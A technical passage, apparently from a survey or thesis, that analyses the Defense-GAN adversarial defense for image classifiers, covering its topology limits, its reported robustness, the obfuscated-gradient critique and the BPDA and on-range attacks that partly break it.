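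Two other papers also compared their own methods with Defense-GAN on attacked CIFAR-10 images. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) argues that reconstruction error alone is not enough and adds the discriminator's score to the search. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shows some Defense-GAN reconstructions in which the object is no longer recognizable. A small generator would be expected to reconstruct such varied images poorly. However, none of these comparisons includes accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with projection, so the accuracy lost to projection alone remains unknown.

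### Why a connected range joins separate classes

A generator may have another limitation that longer training does not remove. Defense-GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian distribution, which forms one connected cloud, whereas images of different classes may form separate clusters. In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) argue that a continuous generator cannot match such data and will produce images that belong to none of the clusters.

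In their model, the images of each class lie on their own bounded surface, and the surfaces do not touch. Each observed image is a point on one of these surfaces plus random noise, which gives every possible image x a probability density p(x). For a threshold λ, the high-density region is the set of images with p(x) ≥ λ.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which this region has a separate piece for each class. The threshold must be low enough for the region to include all the surfaces. Suppose that the noise density is at least λ within a radius ε of every surface point, and that a random noise-free image falls within ε of any given surface point with probability at least ω. The density p is then at least ωλ everywhere on the surfaces, so any threshold λ* ≤ ωλ is low enough. Let δ* be the distance from a surface point beyond which the noise density is below λ*. If every two classes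 are more than 2δ* apart, no piece of the region can contain two of them.

The second theorem concerns a continuous generator whose codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, and data that lie on n_X separate surfaces. By this theorem, if n_Z < n_X, the high-density regions of the generated and real images have different numbers of pieces. It follows that some image has a density of at least λ* under the generator but below λ* in the real data. Defense-GAN uses a single Gaussian, so n_Z = 1. For MNIST, n_X would be ten if each digit formed one separate surface.

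The proof uses the fact that a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. The high-density region of n_Z Gaussians has at most n_Z connected pieces, so its image under G also has at most n_Z. If these pieces have to cover more than n_Z clusters, at least one must extend across the gap between two clusters.

There is a mistake in this argument. The proof assumes that G maps the high-density codes exactly onto the high-density images, but a generator also changes density by stretching. Consider a generator with a one-number code and a one-number output:

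G(z) = z + 3 · tanh(50z)

The codes come from a standard normal distribution, and the density threshold is 0.01. The high-density codes form one interval, from about −2.7 to 2.7. Near zero, G stretches the line by a factor of 151, which reduces the density from 0.399 to 0.0026, below the threshold. The high-density outputs therefore form two pieces, one on each side of zero, at distances of about 2.6 to 5.7. A continuous generator has produced two separate clusters from a single Gaussian, which the theorem rules out.

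The range of a continuous generator is connected because the space of all codes is connected. This weaker statement is still true, and it is enough for Defense-GAN. In the example, G still produces every value between the two clusters, but rarely. Their rarity makes little difference to Defense-GAN because its search does not penalize improbable codes. The weaker statement also applies to generators with short codes, whose images have no density over the whole pixel space.

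If one code produces a 3 and another produces an 8, moving in a straight line from the first to the second changes the generated image continuously, but the classifier's label has to switch at some point. The range therefore contains images on the border between labels, where a tiny change to the code can change the label. The range's connectedness does not determine how close these images are to real digits. If they are all far from any real digit, an attacker with a small distortion limit may not be able to use them.

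The theorem also assumes that the classes are separate, but handwritten 4s and 9s can overlap, as can shirts and coats in Fashion-MNIST. Images between overlapping classes are part of the data, so the generator should produce them.

### Experiments with separate clusters

Jang and colleagues tested the idea on three simple datasets of points in a plane: two interlocking half-circles (two-moons), three spiral arms, and two concentric circles. They sampled 1,000 points from each curve and added a little Gaussian noise. Their generator was Real NVP, an invertible network whose code has as many numbers as its output.

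Researchers compared two ways of training the generator. The class-ignorant generator had one fewer Gaussian than there were classes and was trained without labels. The class-aware generator had one Gaussian per class and learned to map each Gaussian to its own class. In plots of the high-density regions, the class-ignorant generators had joined separate curves with bridges, while the class-aware ones had generally kept them apart.

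The test of Invert-and-Classify used 100 points from each curve, each moved by 0.2 at right angles to the curve, once in each direction. Each moved point was then projected, and the error was the distance from the result to the original point. A perfect defense would have an error of zero.

| Dataset | Mean error, class-ignorant | Mean error, class-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
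| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Class-aware training reduced the error to between 23% and 29% of its previous value. The attack had displaced the points by 0.2. With the class-ignorant generator, the defense left them on average three to eight times that far from their origin. On the spirals, even the class-aware generator left the points farther from their origin than the attack had.

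Jang and colleagues identified two causes of failure. Sometimes the search started on the wrong curve and stayed there, as can happen in any search with several local minima. In other cases it ended on a bridge, at a point that belonged to neither class. The numbers in the table combine both effects, because the class-aware version also started one search in each Gaussian and confined it to that class. The researchers also tested the class-ignorant version with the same number of starts. Its decision boundaries still looked worse, but the researchers give no error figures for that comparison.

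These experiments used an invertible generator, which can reproduce every point in the plane, so an unrestricted search would return the attacked point unchanged. Jang and colleagues therefore had to penalize improbable codes, which Defense-GAN does not do. They also measured distances between points and classified no images, so we cannot use their figures to estimate how much accuracy Defense-GAN loses to bridges on MNIST.

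Giving the generator the right number of Gaussians did not always solve the problem, because their arrangement also mattered. When Jang and colleagues placed the two Gaussians for two-moons side by side instead of one above the other, class-aware training again produced a bridge. They suggest that the generator had to move the two clouds past each other to reach the interlocking curves, and could not do so without entangling them. For real images, nobody knows the right arrangement in advance.

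## The reported robustness and the missing gradient

Samangouei and colleagues expected the search itself to protect the classifier from white-box attacks, because an attacker would have to differentiate through the search. Their tests seemed to confirm this.

### The white-box tests

Samangouei and colleagues attacked four classifiers on all 10,000 test images of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST. Classifiers A, B and C were convolutional networks, and D had only fully connected layers. The researchers had trained all four on reconstructions (Rec), and the defense ran L = 200 search steps from each of R = 10 random codes. FGSM and RAND+FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimized l2 distortion over 100 steps, with a step size of 10 and the constant c fixed at 100. The attacker knew every weight and the random starting codes.

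The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean, no defense | FGSM, no defense | FGSM, defended | RAND+FGSM, defended | CW, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 99.7 | 21.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| MNIST B | 96.2 | 2.2 | 95.6 | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| MNIST C | 99.6 | 33.1 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| MNIST D | 99.2 | 3.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
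| Fashion-MNIST A | 93.4 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST B | 74.7 | 10.2 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST C | 93.3 | 13.9 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST D | 89.2 | 8.2 | 87.5 | 86.2 | 87.5 |

On MNIST, the defended classifiers were 91.6% to 98.9% accurate under all three attacks. Averaged over the attacks and four classifiers, Defense-GAN's accuracy was 97.4% on MNIST and 82.6% on Fashion-MNIST. MagNet averaged 9.8% and 10.7%, and adversarial training averaged 41.5% and 40.5%. Li and Ji later reprinted these results and gave an average of 27.4% for adversarial training on MNIST, but the individual figures in their table average 41.5%.

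The two baselines were not strong defenses. Samangouei and colleagues describe MagNet as effective against attackers who do not know its parameters, but the white-box attacker knew them. Their adversarial training used only images from FGSM, a one-step attack, and CW reduced the trained classifiers' accuracy on MNIST to between 1% and 28%. They did not include adversarial training with multi-step attacks. In the slides for their 2018 conference talk, Athalye and colleagues list that method as one they could not break at all on CIFAR-10.

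On CelebA faces, where the defense used only two starts, accuracy was 90.3% to 92.8% under RAND+FGSM and about the same under FGSM. CW lowered it to 74.7% to 82.1%, the largest effect of any white-box attack on a defended classifier relative to its clean accuracy. But an attack without a distortion limit should have brought accuracy close to zero.

### Flagging images with a large reconstruction error

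Samangouei and colleagues also proposed using the reconstruction error to detect attacks. They expected clean images to lie closer to the generator's range than adversarial ones, so their rule flags an image as attacked if

‖G(z*) − x‖₂² > θ

for some threshold θ. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean images. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one.

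The researchers drew these curves for the test images of both datasets and their FGSM versions, which they had made with a substitute network. Detection worked well when L and R were large. The number of restarts mattered a great deal, which makes sense because a clean digit whose search ends in the wrong basin also has a large error and so looks like an attack. When ε was very small, the rule could no longer catch attacks without flagging many clean images.

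FGSM at ε = 0.3 is an easy attack to detect by reconstruction error. It can change an MNIST image by a squared distance of up to 784 × 0.3² ≈ 70.6, compared with 7.8 at ε = 0.1. A perturbation of length 1.36, the average that Carlini and Wagner needed against an undefended digit classifier, has a squared length of only 1.8. The detection tests did not include such perturbations, or an attacker who knew the detection rule and tried to keep the reconstruction error low. An adversarial image inside the generator's range would pass any threshold, since its distance from the range is zero.

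### Differentiating through the search

The Defense-GAN paper argues in an appendix that white-box attacks would fail. The generator and the classifier together form an ordinary network, and an attacker can easily backpropagate through both. The obstacle is the search, because the final code z_L depends on z_{L−1}, which depends on z_{L−2}, and so on back to the random start, and the image x enters at every step. Following all of these dependencies to compute the gradient is called unrolling the loop. Samangouei and colleagues argue that this requires L nested applications of the chain rule and large tables of derivatives, and that the computation becomes prohibitive as L grows.

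Backpropagation takes less computation than this suggests because it carries a single vector backward through the steps and never has to build the full tables. Each backward step takes only a few times as long as the forward step, although the computer has to store or recompute the intermediate results. According to Athalye and colleagues, the white-box attack in the Defense-GAN paper unrolled the search. If so, the computation was manageable at L = 200. They also argue that an attacker's computing time should not count as robustness in principle. If adversarial images exist for two defenses, one defense is not more robust just because finding them takes ten times longer.

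A gradient that an attacker can compute may still be useless. Let Sₜ be the table showing how the code after t steps changes with each pixel of x. Differentiating the update rule of the search gives

Sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Sₜ + 2η J(zₜ)ᵀ, with S₀ = 0

where Hₜ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the reconstruction error with respect to the code. The second term is the direct effect of x on the current step. The first carries forward the effects of all earlier steps and multiplies them by I − ηHₜ each time.

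If this factor shrinks a direction by 5% per step, the effect of the first step falls to 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, after 200 steps. The factor exceeds 1 where the error surface curves downward, as it does near the hump between two basins, and growth of 5% per step would multiply the effect by about 17,000 over 200 steps. Chen and colleagues expect the gradient of a long search to vanish, and compare this to the same problem in recurrent neural networks, which also apply one operation many times.

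Samangouei and colleagues support their argument with one experimental result. Under white-box FGSM, classifier A scored 98.8% with L = 200 but only 94.7% with L = 25, and they conclude that a longer loop makes the defense more robust. However, short loops also reconstruct clean images badly. For Model F, accuracy on clean MNIST images was 98.6% with 200 steps and 92.7% with 25, a larger difference than the one they attribute to the attack. Model F is a different network, so the comparison is not exact, but reconstruction quality alone could account for the result.

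### Obfuscated gradients and their warning signs

Researchers already used the term gradient masking for defenses that leave an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term obfuscated gradients for defenses whose design necessarily has this effect. Some defenses shatter the gradient with an operation that has no derivative or a misleading one. Others make the gradient random by changing the image or the network unpredictably on each run. A third group uses long chains of computation, which can make the gradient vanish or explode, and Athalye and colleagues put Defense-GAN here. It also shares some features with the other two groups, since it starts from random points and can switch abruptly from one start's result to another's.

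Adversarial images can still exist when gradients are obfuscated, and a test that relies on those gradients will miss them. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that this may have happened:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack without a distortion limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient-based attacks find none.
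- A larger distortion limit does not make the attack more successful.

They apply only one of these to Defense-GAN, the one about unlimited distortion. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn a 7 into a perfect 1, so every classifier should fail. They point out that CW nevertheless made the most vulnerable model misclassify only 30% of images and the strongest under 5%, and they conclude that unrolling the search probably breaks the gradients. Their figures do not match the MNIST rates in the Defense-GAN paper, which were even lower, from 1.1% to 8.4%.

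CW was also weaker here than it should have been. Against the undefended MNIST classifiers, it left 3.2% to 14.1% of images correctly labelled. Carlini and Wagner's own version ran 100 times as many steps and, with c this large, always succeeded on digits. The attack's settings may therefore explain some of its failures against Defense-GAN, but they cannot explain most of them, because the same attack fooled the undefended classifiers on at least 85.9% of images.

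Comparing the black-box and white-box results in the Defense-GAN paper's tables is even more revealing. For each dataset below, both columns give the accuracy of the Rec version under FGSM with ε = 0.3. The black-box columns show results for two substitute networks.

| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8 | 93.1 and 91.4 | 87.9 | 58.6 and 47.9 |
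| B | 95.6 | 90.6 and 88.4 | 62.9 | 49.4 and 37.2 |
| C | 98.9 | 93.6 and 92.2 | 89.6 | 52.9 and 48.7 |
| D | 98.0 | 92.7 and 91.6 | 87.5 | 57.8 and 40.1 |

In all sixteen comparisons, the black-box attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did. A white-box attacker could have trained the same substitute network and submitted the same images, so robust accuracy under white-box attack cannot be higher than black-box accuracy. The published results were therefore enough to show, without a new attack, that the white-box figures were too high. For classifier A, white-box accuracy could be at most about 91% on MNIST and 48% on Fashion-MNIST.

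On MNIST, only Defense-GAN shows this reversal. White-box FGSM did more damage than black-box FGSM to the undefended classifiers and to those protected by MagNet or adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training also shows the reversal for classifiers A, C and D, which fits the finding of Tramèr and colleagues that training on one-step attacks can make a network's local gradient point the wrong way.

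The one-step FGSM also did at least as well as the iterative CW against most of the eight defended classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. FGSM produced lower accuracy on four and the same accuracy on three, and CW was clearly better only on MNIST classifier B. Most of these differences are small, and CW, unlike FGSM, is designed to keep distortion low. But CW had no distortion limit, so it should still have reduced accuracy much more than FGSM did. On CelebA, CW produced accuracy 10 to 17 points lower than FGSM, so the gradient there cannot have been completely useless.

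The paper does not test for the remaining two signs. It varies ε only in black-box attacks, where a larger ε lowered accuracy as expected, and it does not report a random search for adversarial images.

White-box FGSM may have had almost no effect on MNIST. Under this attack, the defended classifiers scored 0.6 to 1.2 points below their undefended accuracy on clean images. For Model F, the standard search alone left 1.4% of clean digits mislabelled. The paper does not report clean accuracy with projection for classifiers A to D, so an exact comparison is impossible, but projection alone would probably have lowered their accuracy about as much as projection and attack together.

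The Fashion-MNIST results suggest the same. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the low black-box accuracy on that dataset to the size of the perturbation. But size alone cannot explain it, because their white-box attack used the same ε and classifiers A, C and D still labelled nearly 90% of the images correctly.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a small gradient would not have stopped it. The gradient must have been exactly zero at many pixels, perhaps through rounding, or its signs must have been unhelpful. FGSM leaves a pixel unchanged where the gradient is zero, and if the signs are random it adds random noise, most of which projection should remove. The published accuracies fit either explanation. Telling the attacker the random starts also made little difference. One would expect this if the attack was not getting useful information from the search, but it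 could also happen if most searches reached the same result from any start.

The original accuracy figures appear to be correct. In their talk slides, Athalye and colleagues say they reproduced the claims made for the defenses they studied against the weak attacks the defenders had first tried. The dispute is about whether those attacks measured robustness.

### The exact derivative of the projection

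The exact projection usually has a derivative, and an attacker can find it without unrolling anything. At the best code z*, the reconstruction error has zero slope:

J(z*)ᵀ (G(z*) − x) = 0

Geometrically, the line from the image to its projection is perpendicular to the range. If x changes slightly, z* has to move so that this condition still holds. Differentiating the condition with respect to x gives

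(JᵀJ + K) · dz*/dx − Jᵀ = 0, where K = Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z*) − xᵢ) ∇²Gᵢ(z*)

The sum runs over the pixels. K depends on how the range curves and on how far x lies from it. Solving for dz*/dx and multiplying by J gives the derivative of the projected image P(x) = G(z*):

dP/dx = J (JᵀJ + K)⁻¹ Jᵀ

Chen and colleagues write the derivative of the code as −H⁻¹g. Here H = 2(JᵀJ + K) is the Hessian of the reconstruction error, and g = −2Jᵀ is its mixed derivative with respect to the code and the image.

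The formula requires a smooth generator, a single closest point and an invertible matrix JᵀJ + K. It fails for an image exactly halfway between two parts of the range, where the projection jumps. It also fails at the kinks of the generator's ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Neither problem should affect most images.

A generator whose range is the unit circle makes the formula easy to check. Let

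G(z) = (cos z, sin z) and x = (2, 0)

The closest point on the circle is (1, 0), so z* = 0. There, J is the column (0, 1), and the second derivative of G is (−1, 0). The difference G(z*) − x is (−1, 0). Therefore JᵀJ = 1, K = (−1)(−1) = 1, and

```
dP/dx = | 0   0   |
        | 0   0.5 |
```

Increasing the first pixel moves the image straight away from the circle and doesn't change the projection. If x moves from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), the projected point stays at (1, 0). Changing the second pixel moves the image parallel to the circle, and the projection halves the change. If x moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.1), the projected point shifts to about (0.999, 0.050).

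The factor is one half because x is twice as far from the centre as the circle is. For x = (0.5, 0), inside the circle, K is −0.5 and the factor is 2, so projection doubles a small perturbation along the range. At the centre, every point of the circle is equally close, so the derivative does not exist.

For an image that already lies in the range, K is zero. The projection then removes the part of a small perturbation that points out of the range and leaves the part along the range unchanged. With a code of 100 numbers, the attacker still has up to 100 directions. The gradient through the exact projection disappears only if the classifier's loss is flat in all of these directions, and nothing in the design of Defense-GAN ensures that.

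Chen and colleagues warn that inverting the Hessian at every step of an attack takes a lot of computation when the code is long. For a code of 100 numbers, the Hessian has only 100 rows and columns. An attacker can build each column with a few gradient computations, while the defense already performs 2,000 gradient steps for each image. Computing the exact derivative should therefore be practical for the small generators in these experiments.

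Unrolling also leads to this derivative if the search runs long enough. In the circle example with a step size of 0.05, a search that starts very close to z = 0 shrinks the effect of earlier steps by a factor of 0.8 each time. The derivative of the code with respect to the second pixel after t steps is

0.5 · (1 − 0.8ᵗ)

This equals 0.34 after 5 steps and 0.49 after 20, approaching the exact value of 0.5. Early steps lose their influence, as the vanishing-gradient argument predicts, but x also enters the later steps directly, so the total does not vanish. A theorem by Chen and colleagues uses the same fact: close to the solution, the last few steps are enough for a good approximation.

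A bad starting point makes the unrolled derivative misleading for many steps. If the search begins at z = 3, almost opposite the solution, the derivative after 15 steps is about −3.4, which has the wrong sign and is nearly seven times too large in magnitude. After 25 steps, the generated point is within 0.2 of the correct one, but the derivative is still about −0.34. It reaches 0.47 only after 40 steps.

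*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, 2022) analyses this problem for gradient descent on quadratic functions, which have a single bowl. With a large step size, the derivative eventually converges quickly, but it may first go through a very long phase without improving. A smaller step size avoids this phase but slows convergence. More generally, *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) reports that under standard conditions the derivatives eventually converge at the same rate as the search, although their error can grow at first.

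Defense-GAN stops its search after 200 steps, whether or not it has converged. If an attacker knows the random starts, differentiating through the unrolled steps still gives the correct gradient of what the defense computes. But if the search is unfinished, that gradient may hold only for very small changes to the image, and FGSM changes each pixel by 0.3 in one step. An attacker may do better with a simpler gradient that ignores the details of the search, which is the idea behind Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

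## Attacking by approximating the projection's gradient

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) attacks a defense whose gradient is missing or misleading. The attacker runs the real defense, but computes the gradient as if a simpler, differentiable function had produced the output. Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA mainly for operations such as rounding, which have no useful derivative. They note that it can also give a better gradient when the operation is differentiable, as Defense-GAN's search is.

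### Treating the projection as the identity

The simplest substitute for a defense that cleans images is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. If P is the projection and C the classifier, the approximation is

∇ₓ C(P(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ C(u), evaluated at u = P(x)

The attacker projects the current image x, computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the projected image, and uses it as if it were the gradient with respect to x.

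Athalye and colleagues justify this by assuming that P(x) ≈ x, since a cleaning step should change an image only a little. However, two functions with similar values can have very different derivatives. Rounding a pixel to the nearest hundredth changes it by at most 0.005, but the derivative of the rounded value is zero almost everywhere. The identity still works well as an approximation for rounding because both functions change by about the same amount over larger changes in the input. If the attacker raises a pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, the rounded value also rises by 0.3. The researchers describe the approximate gradient as imperfect but useful enough when averaged over many steps.

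The attacker uses the approximation only on the backward pass. An attacker who also skipped the projection on the forward pass would be attacking the undefended classifier, and the projection might remove the resulting perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a different kind of generative model.

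BPDA can also use closer approximations than the identity. Thermometer encoding, another defense in the same study, converts each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden switches from zero to one with gradual ramps on the backward pass. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% while changing each pixel by at most 0.015. The defenders' own attack had left accuracy at 50% with a limit of 0.031. For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues used the identity.

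### The attack loop and its cost

The attack on Defense-GAN also penalized l2 distortion. Athalye and colleagues do not write out its objective, but they say that their l2 attacks follow Carlini and Wagner's formulation. In that form, the attacker minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(C(P(x′)))

where ℓ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and c weighs the two terms as before. With the identity approximation, the gradient is

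2(x′ − x) + c · v, where v = ∇ᵤ ℓ(C(u)) at u = P(x′)

The first term pulls the image back toward the original, and the second pushes it toward a wrong label. A basic version of the loop is:

```
x_adv = x
repeat:
    u = P(x_adv)                  (full search, all restarts)
    if C(u) is wrong and x_adv is the closest success so far:
        save x_adv
    v = gradient of loss(C(u)) with respect to u
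    x_adv = x_adv - step * (2 * (x_adv - x) + c * v)
    clip every pixel of x_adv to the interval from 0 to 1
```

The backward pass takes little of the attack's computation because it goes only through the classifier. The forward pass takes nearly all of it, because it repeats the whole search for a latent code every time the attacker changes the image.

According to Jalal and colleagues, Athalye's team ran the projection with 20,000 gradient steps and 20 random restarts, using a step size of 500 and a momentum of 0.7. That is 400,000 gradient steps per projection, 200 times as many as in the original setting. At the speed Samangouei and colleagues measured on their GPU, each projection would take about 83 seconds. Projecting all 10,000 MNIST test images one at a time would take more than nine days, and attacking them all with 100 iterations each would take over two and a half years.

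Athalye and colleagues say they evaluated MNIST defenses on the whole test set. They presumably processed many images in parallel, used faster hardware or shortened the search during the attack, but their paper doesn't give these details.

### The result on MNIST

Athalye and colleagues attacked a system with a WGAN, which they had trained using code by Gulrajani and colleagues, and a five-layer convolutional classifier with 99.3% accuracy on clean digits. The classifier seems to have been trained on ordinary images (Orig), because their paper does not mention training on reconstructions. The white-box results in the Defense-GAN paper were for Rec, with a different classifier and a much shorter search, so the two sets of figures are not for exactly the same system.

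BPDA reduced accuracy to 55%, with a per-pixel distortion of at most 0.0051 on the successful attacks. Multiplying by the 784 pixels gives an l2 length of 4.0, or a root-mean-square change of about 0.14 per pixel. That length is 2.8 times the average needed to fool the undefended classifier, but less than half that of the largest perturbation FGSM could make with ε = 0.3. White-box FGSM had left the defended MNIST classifiers at 95.6% accuracy or higher.

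The paper does not report accuracy on clean images with the projection on, so the projection alone may have caused some of the errors. It probably caused few, because the search was so long. In tests by Samangouei and colleagues, the Orig classifier labeled 99.7% of clean digits correctly when the projection used 1,600 steps and ten restarts.

Athalye and colleagues give slightly different figures for the attack's success rate. The main text reports 45%, which matches 55% remaining accuracy if "success" covers every mislabelled image. The appendix first reports 50% success and later 55% accuracy. These cannot both be exact counts from one run, since mislabelling half of the images would leave accuracy at 50% at most. The 50% may be rounded. It could also come from a separate run, which could give a different result because the search is random and an image that fools the defense once may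 not do so again.

Athalye and colleagues and Jalal and colleagues also disagree about what 0.0051 measures. The former call it the maximum distortion of the successful attacks, while the latter call it an average. If it was the maximum, the defense keeps 55% accuracy against this attack when distortion is limited to 0.0051. If it was an average, some successful images exceeded that distortion, and accuracy at a strict limit of 0.0051 would be higher than 55%.

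### Why the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the images

Athalye and colleagues do not explain why BPDA worked only partly here. They say that, in general, the method's substitute function should be similar to the real one. The following reasons are inferences from how the projection works, and no experiment in the paper tests them separately.

The most likely reason is that the identity passes on parts of the gradient that the real projection removes. The exact derivative keeps only changes along the range, which has at most 100 directions for a 100-number code. The identity keeps all 784 directions, so the attacker uses some of the distortion on changes that never reach the classifier. Taking more steps corrects the error for rounding but not for the projection, which removes large moves off the range as well as small ones.

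A rough calculation shows how much extra distortion the approximation requires. Suppose the classifier's gradient points in a random direction relative to the range. As with a random perturbation, only about 13% of its squared length lies along the range on average. To first order, a perturbation in the direction of the full gradient then has only 13% of its intended effect on the loss, so the attacker needs 7.8 times as much distortion as without the defense. An attacker who used the exact derivative of the projection would push only along the range and need 2.8 times as much, rather than 7.8.

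By this estimate, BPDA would have needed perturbations with an average l2 length of about 11 to fool the classifier. It succeeded on 45% of images with perturbations of length 4.0 or less, so for those images the gradient was probably better aligned with the generator's range than a random direction would be.

Outward movement can also make later steps less effective. Take the generator from the previous section whose range is the unit circle, and a clean image at (1, 0). Suppose the classifier's gradient at every point of the circle has an outward component of 3 and a component of 1 around the circle. The classifier makes a mistake once the projected point has moved 30 degrees around the circle. The shortest perturbation that achieves this has length 0.5.

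BPDA with small steps and no distortion penalty moves outward three times as fast as it moves sideways. The further out the image is, the less a sideways step turns its projection. At distance r from the centre, the projected point has moved by an angle of

ln(r) / 3 radians

Reaching 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, requires r = 4.8. By then the image is about 4.0 from where it started, eight times the necessary distance. An attack with the exact derivative would stay on the circle and reach the same angle with a perturbation of 0.52. The l2 penalty would limit the outward drift, but it would also reduce the useful sideways movement.

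A second possible reason is that the projection can jump between different parts of the range. In the parabola example, changing one pixel by 0.02 could move the exact projection by about 1.4, while under the identity approximation it would move by only 0.02. After such a jump, the gradient from the previous step may be unrelated to the new projected image. A jump can help the attacker if it ends at a different digit, but the attacker can't use the identity to find the jumps.

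Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, describe the same problem in their own defense, which uses an iterative search with a random start to add strong noise to each image before classification. A small change to the starting point usually leads to the same local minimum, so the measured gradient is zero. A slightly larger change can lead to another minimum, which makes the measured gradient very large. BPDA found adversarial images when the search had one or two steps, but hardly any when the search had more than four.

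That result only partly applies to Defense-GAN. Xiao and Zheng approximated the operations inside every search step, so the errors accumulated with each step, and their defense was designed to change images considerably. Athalye and colleagues replaced the whole projection with a single identity function, so a longer search did not add approximations. But the jumps can occur in any search over a function with several minima.

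The random starting codes may also have hindered the attack. Attackers usually handle randomness with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several runs of the defense. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten runs at each step against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the larger of two distortion limits. They do not mention such averaging for Defense-GAN, where ten runs per step would have meant four million gradient steps. Running more attack iterations or trying many values of c would also have taken a long time because the forward pass was slow.

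Randomness was probably a smaller problem in this test than it would have been at the original setting. Jalal and colleagues say reconstructions can vary a lot from run to run when the search has only 200 steps. A search with 20,000 steps and 20 restarts should return nearly the same image more often. But the loss of gradient components would occur even if the search found the exact projection every time.

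The attack on PixelDefend used the same identity approximation and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 9%. PixelDefend searches for a more probable image within a small distance of its input, so its output has to stay close to what the attacker submitted. Defense-GAN has no such limit, so the identity may be a worse approximation for it, which would help explain why its accuracy under attack was still 55%. But CIFAR-10 classifiers are also easier to fool than MNIST classifiers, so the dataset may account for much of the gap.

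The remaining 55% is therefore an upper bound on robustness. Jalal and colleagues later reduced accuracy to 3% with the same search settings and a distortion limit of 0.0051, so BPDA had missed adversarial images for most of the remaining digits.

### A partial break and an open challenge

Athalye and colleagues studied eight defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They counted six of these as completely circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partially circumvented. They were less careful in the paper's conclusion, which refers to "circumventing seven of eight accepted defenses" without that distinction. In the slides for their ICML talk that July, the total had grown to nine defenses, but Defense-GAN was still the only partial break.

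Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy is the highest in the paper's summary of results, but this doesn't make it a stronger defense than adversarial training with multi-step attacks, which has 47%. The 55% is for MNIST under an l2 measure and the 47% is for CIFAR-10 under an l-infinity limit, and the researchers warn that results on different datasets are hard to compare.

According to the slides, the team showed its results to the researchers who proposed the defenses. Samangouei and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2018, about three months after the attack paper first appeared, but do not seem to have published a reply to the attack.

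Nicholas Carlini, one of the three attackers, presented Defense-GAN as an open problem in the ICML talk. The slides by Athalye and colleagues list it under "Challenging Suggestions" for people who want to learn to break defenses before building their own, with a note that the team had broken it "only partially".

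## Adversarial images inside the generator's range

BPDA approximates the gradient of the projection, but Athalye and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't need this gradient. They assumed that the projection is exact, meaning that it returns any image in the generator's range unchanged. The attacker can therefore search for an on-range adversarial image, which is an image G(z) that is close to the original digit but that the classifier mislabels.

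An adversarial image inside the generator's range and close to a real image would disprove a premise that Samangouei and colleagues left unstated, that the range contains no misclassified images close to real ones. How far such images lie from real ones also tests the premise that adversarial perturbations point mostly out of the range.

### The attack on an exact projection

For a test image x, the attacker looks for the code z that minimizes

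‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(C(G(z)))

The first term keeps the generated image close to x, and ℓ again falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The search starts at the code of x's own projection. Its gradient with respect to the code is

J(z)ᵀ · (2(G(z) − x) + c · v)

where v is the gradient of ℓ with respect to the generated image. BPDA uses an expression like the one in brackets to move the pixels directly. Multiplying it by J(z)ᵀ turns it into a change to the code, so the image can move only along the range.

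Here the gradient can't vanish or explode over the 200 or more steps of the defense's search, because the computation skips those steps and passes through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterization. The attacker replaces the image with a function of another variable, and chooses the function so that the defense leaves all its outputs unchanged. If the projection is exact, the generator is such a function.

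Each attack ran for 50,000 steps and took less than a minute. This was much less computation than in the BPDA test, where a single projection took 400,000 steps.

The attack succeeded on every image. The mean per-pixel distortion was 0.0027, or an l2 length of about 2.1, compared with 0.0019 and 1.45 for the undefended classifier, so the attacker needed 46% more distortion. A perturbation of length 2.1 is as large as switching four or five pixels from black to white, and one of length 1.45 is as large as switching about two.

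The 100% success rate means little by itself, because the attack had no distortion limit. Athalye and colleagues' summary of results lists the principle behind the defense as having 0% accuracy. But 2.1 is only the mean distortion, so under a strict limit of 2.1 some images would presumably have still been classified correctly. They also don't report asking people to label the images, so a few of the generated digits may have changed into other digits.

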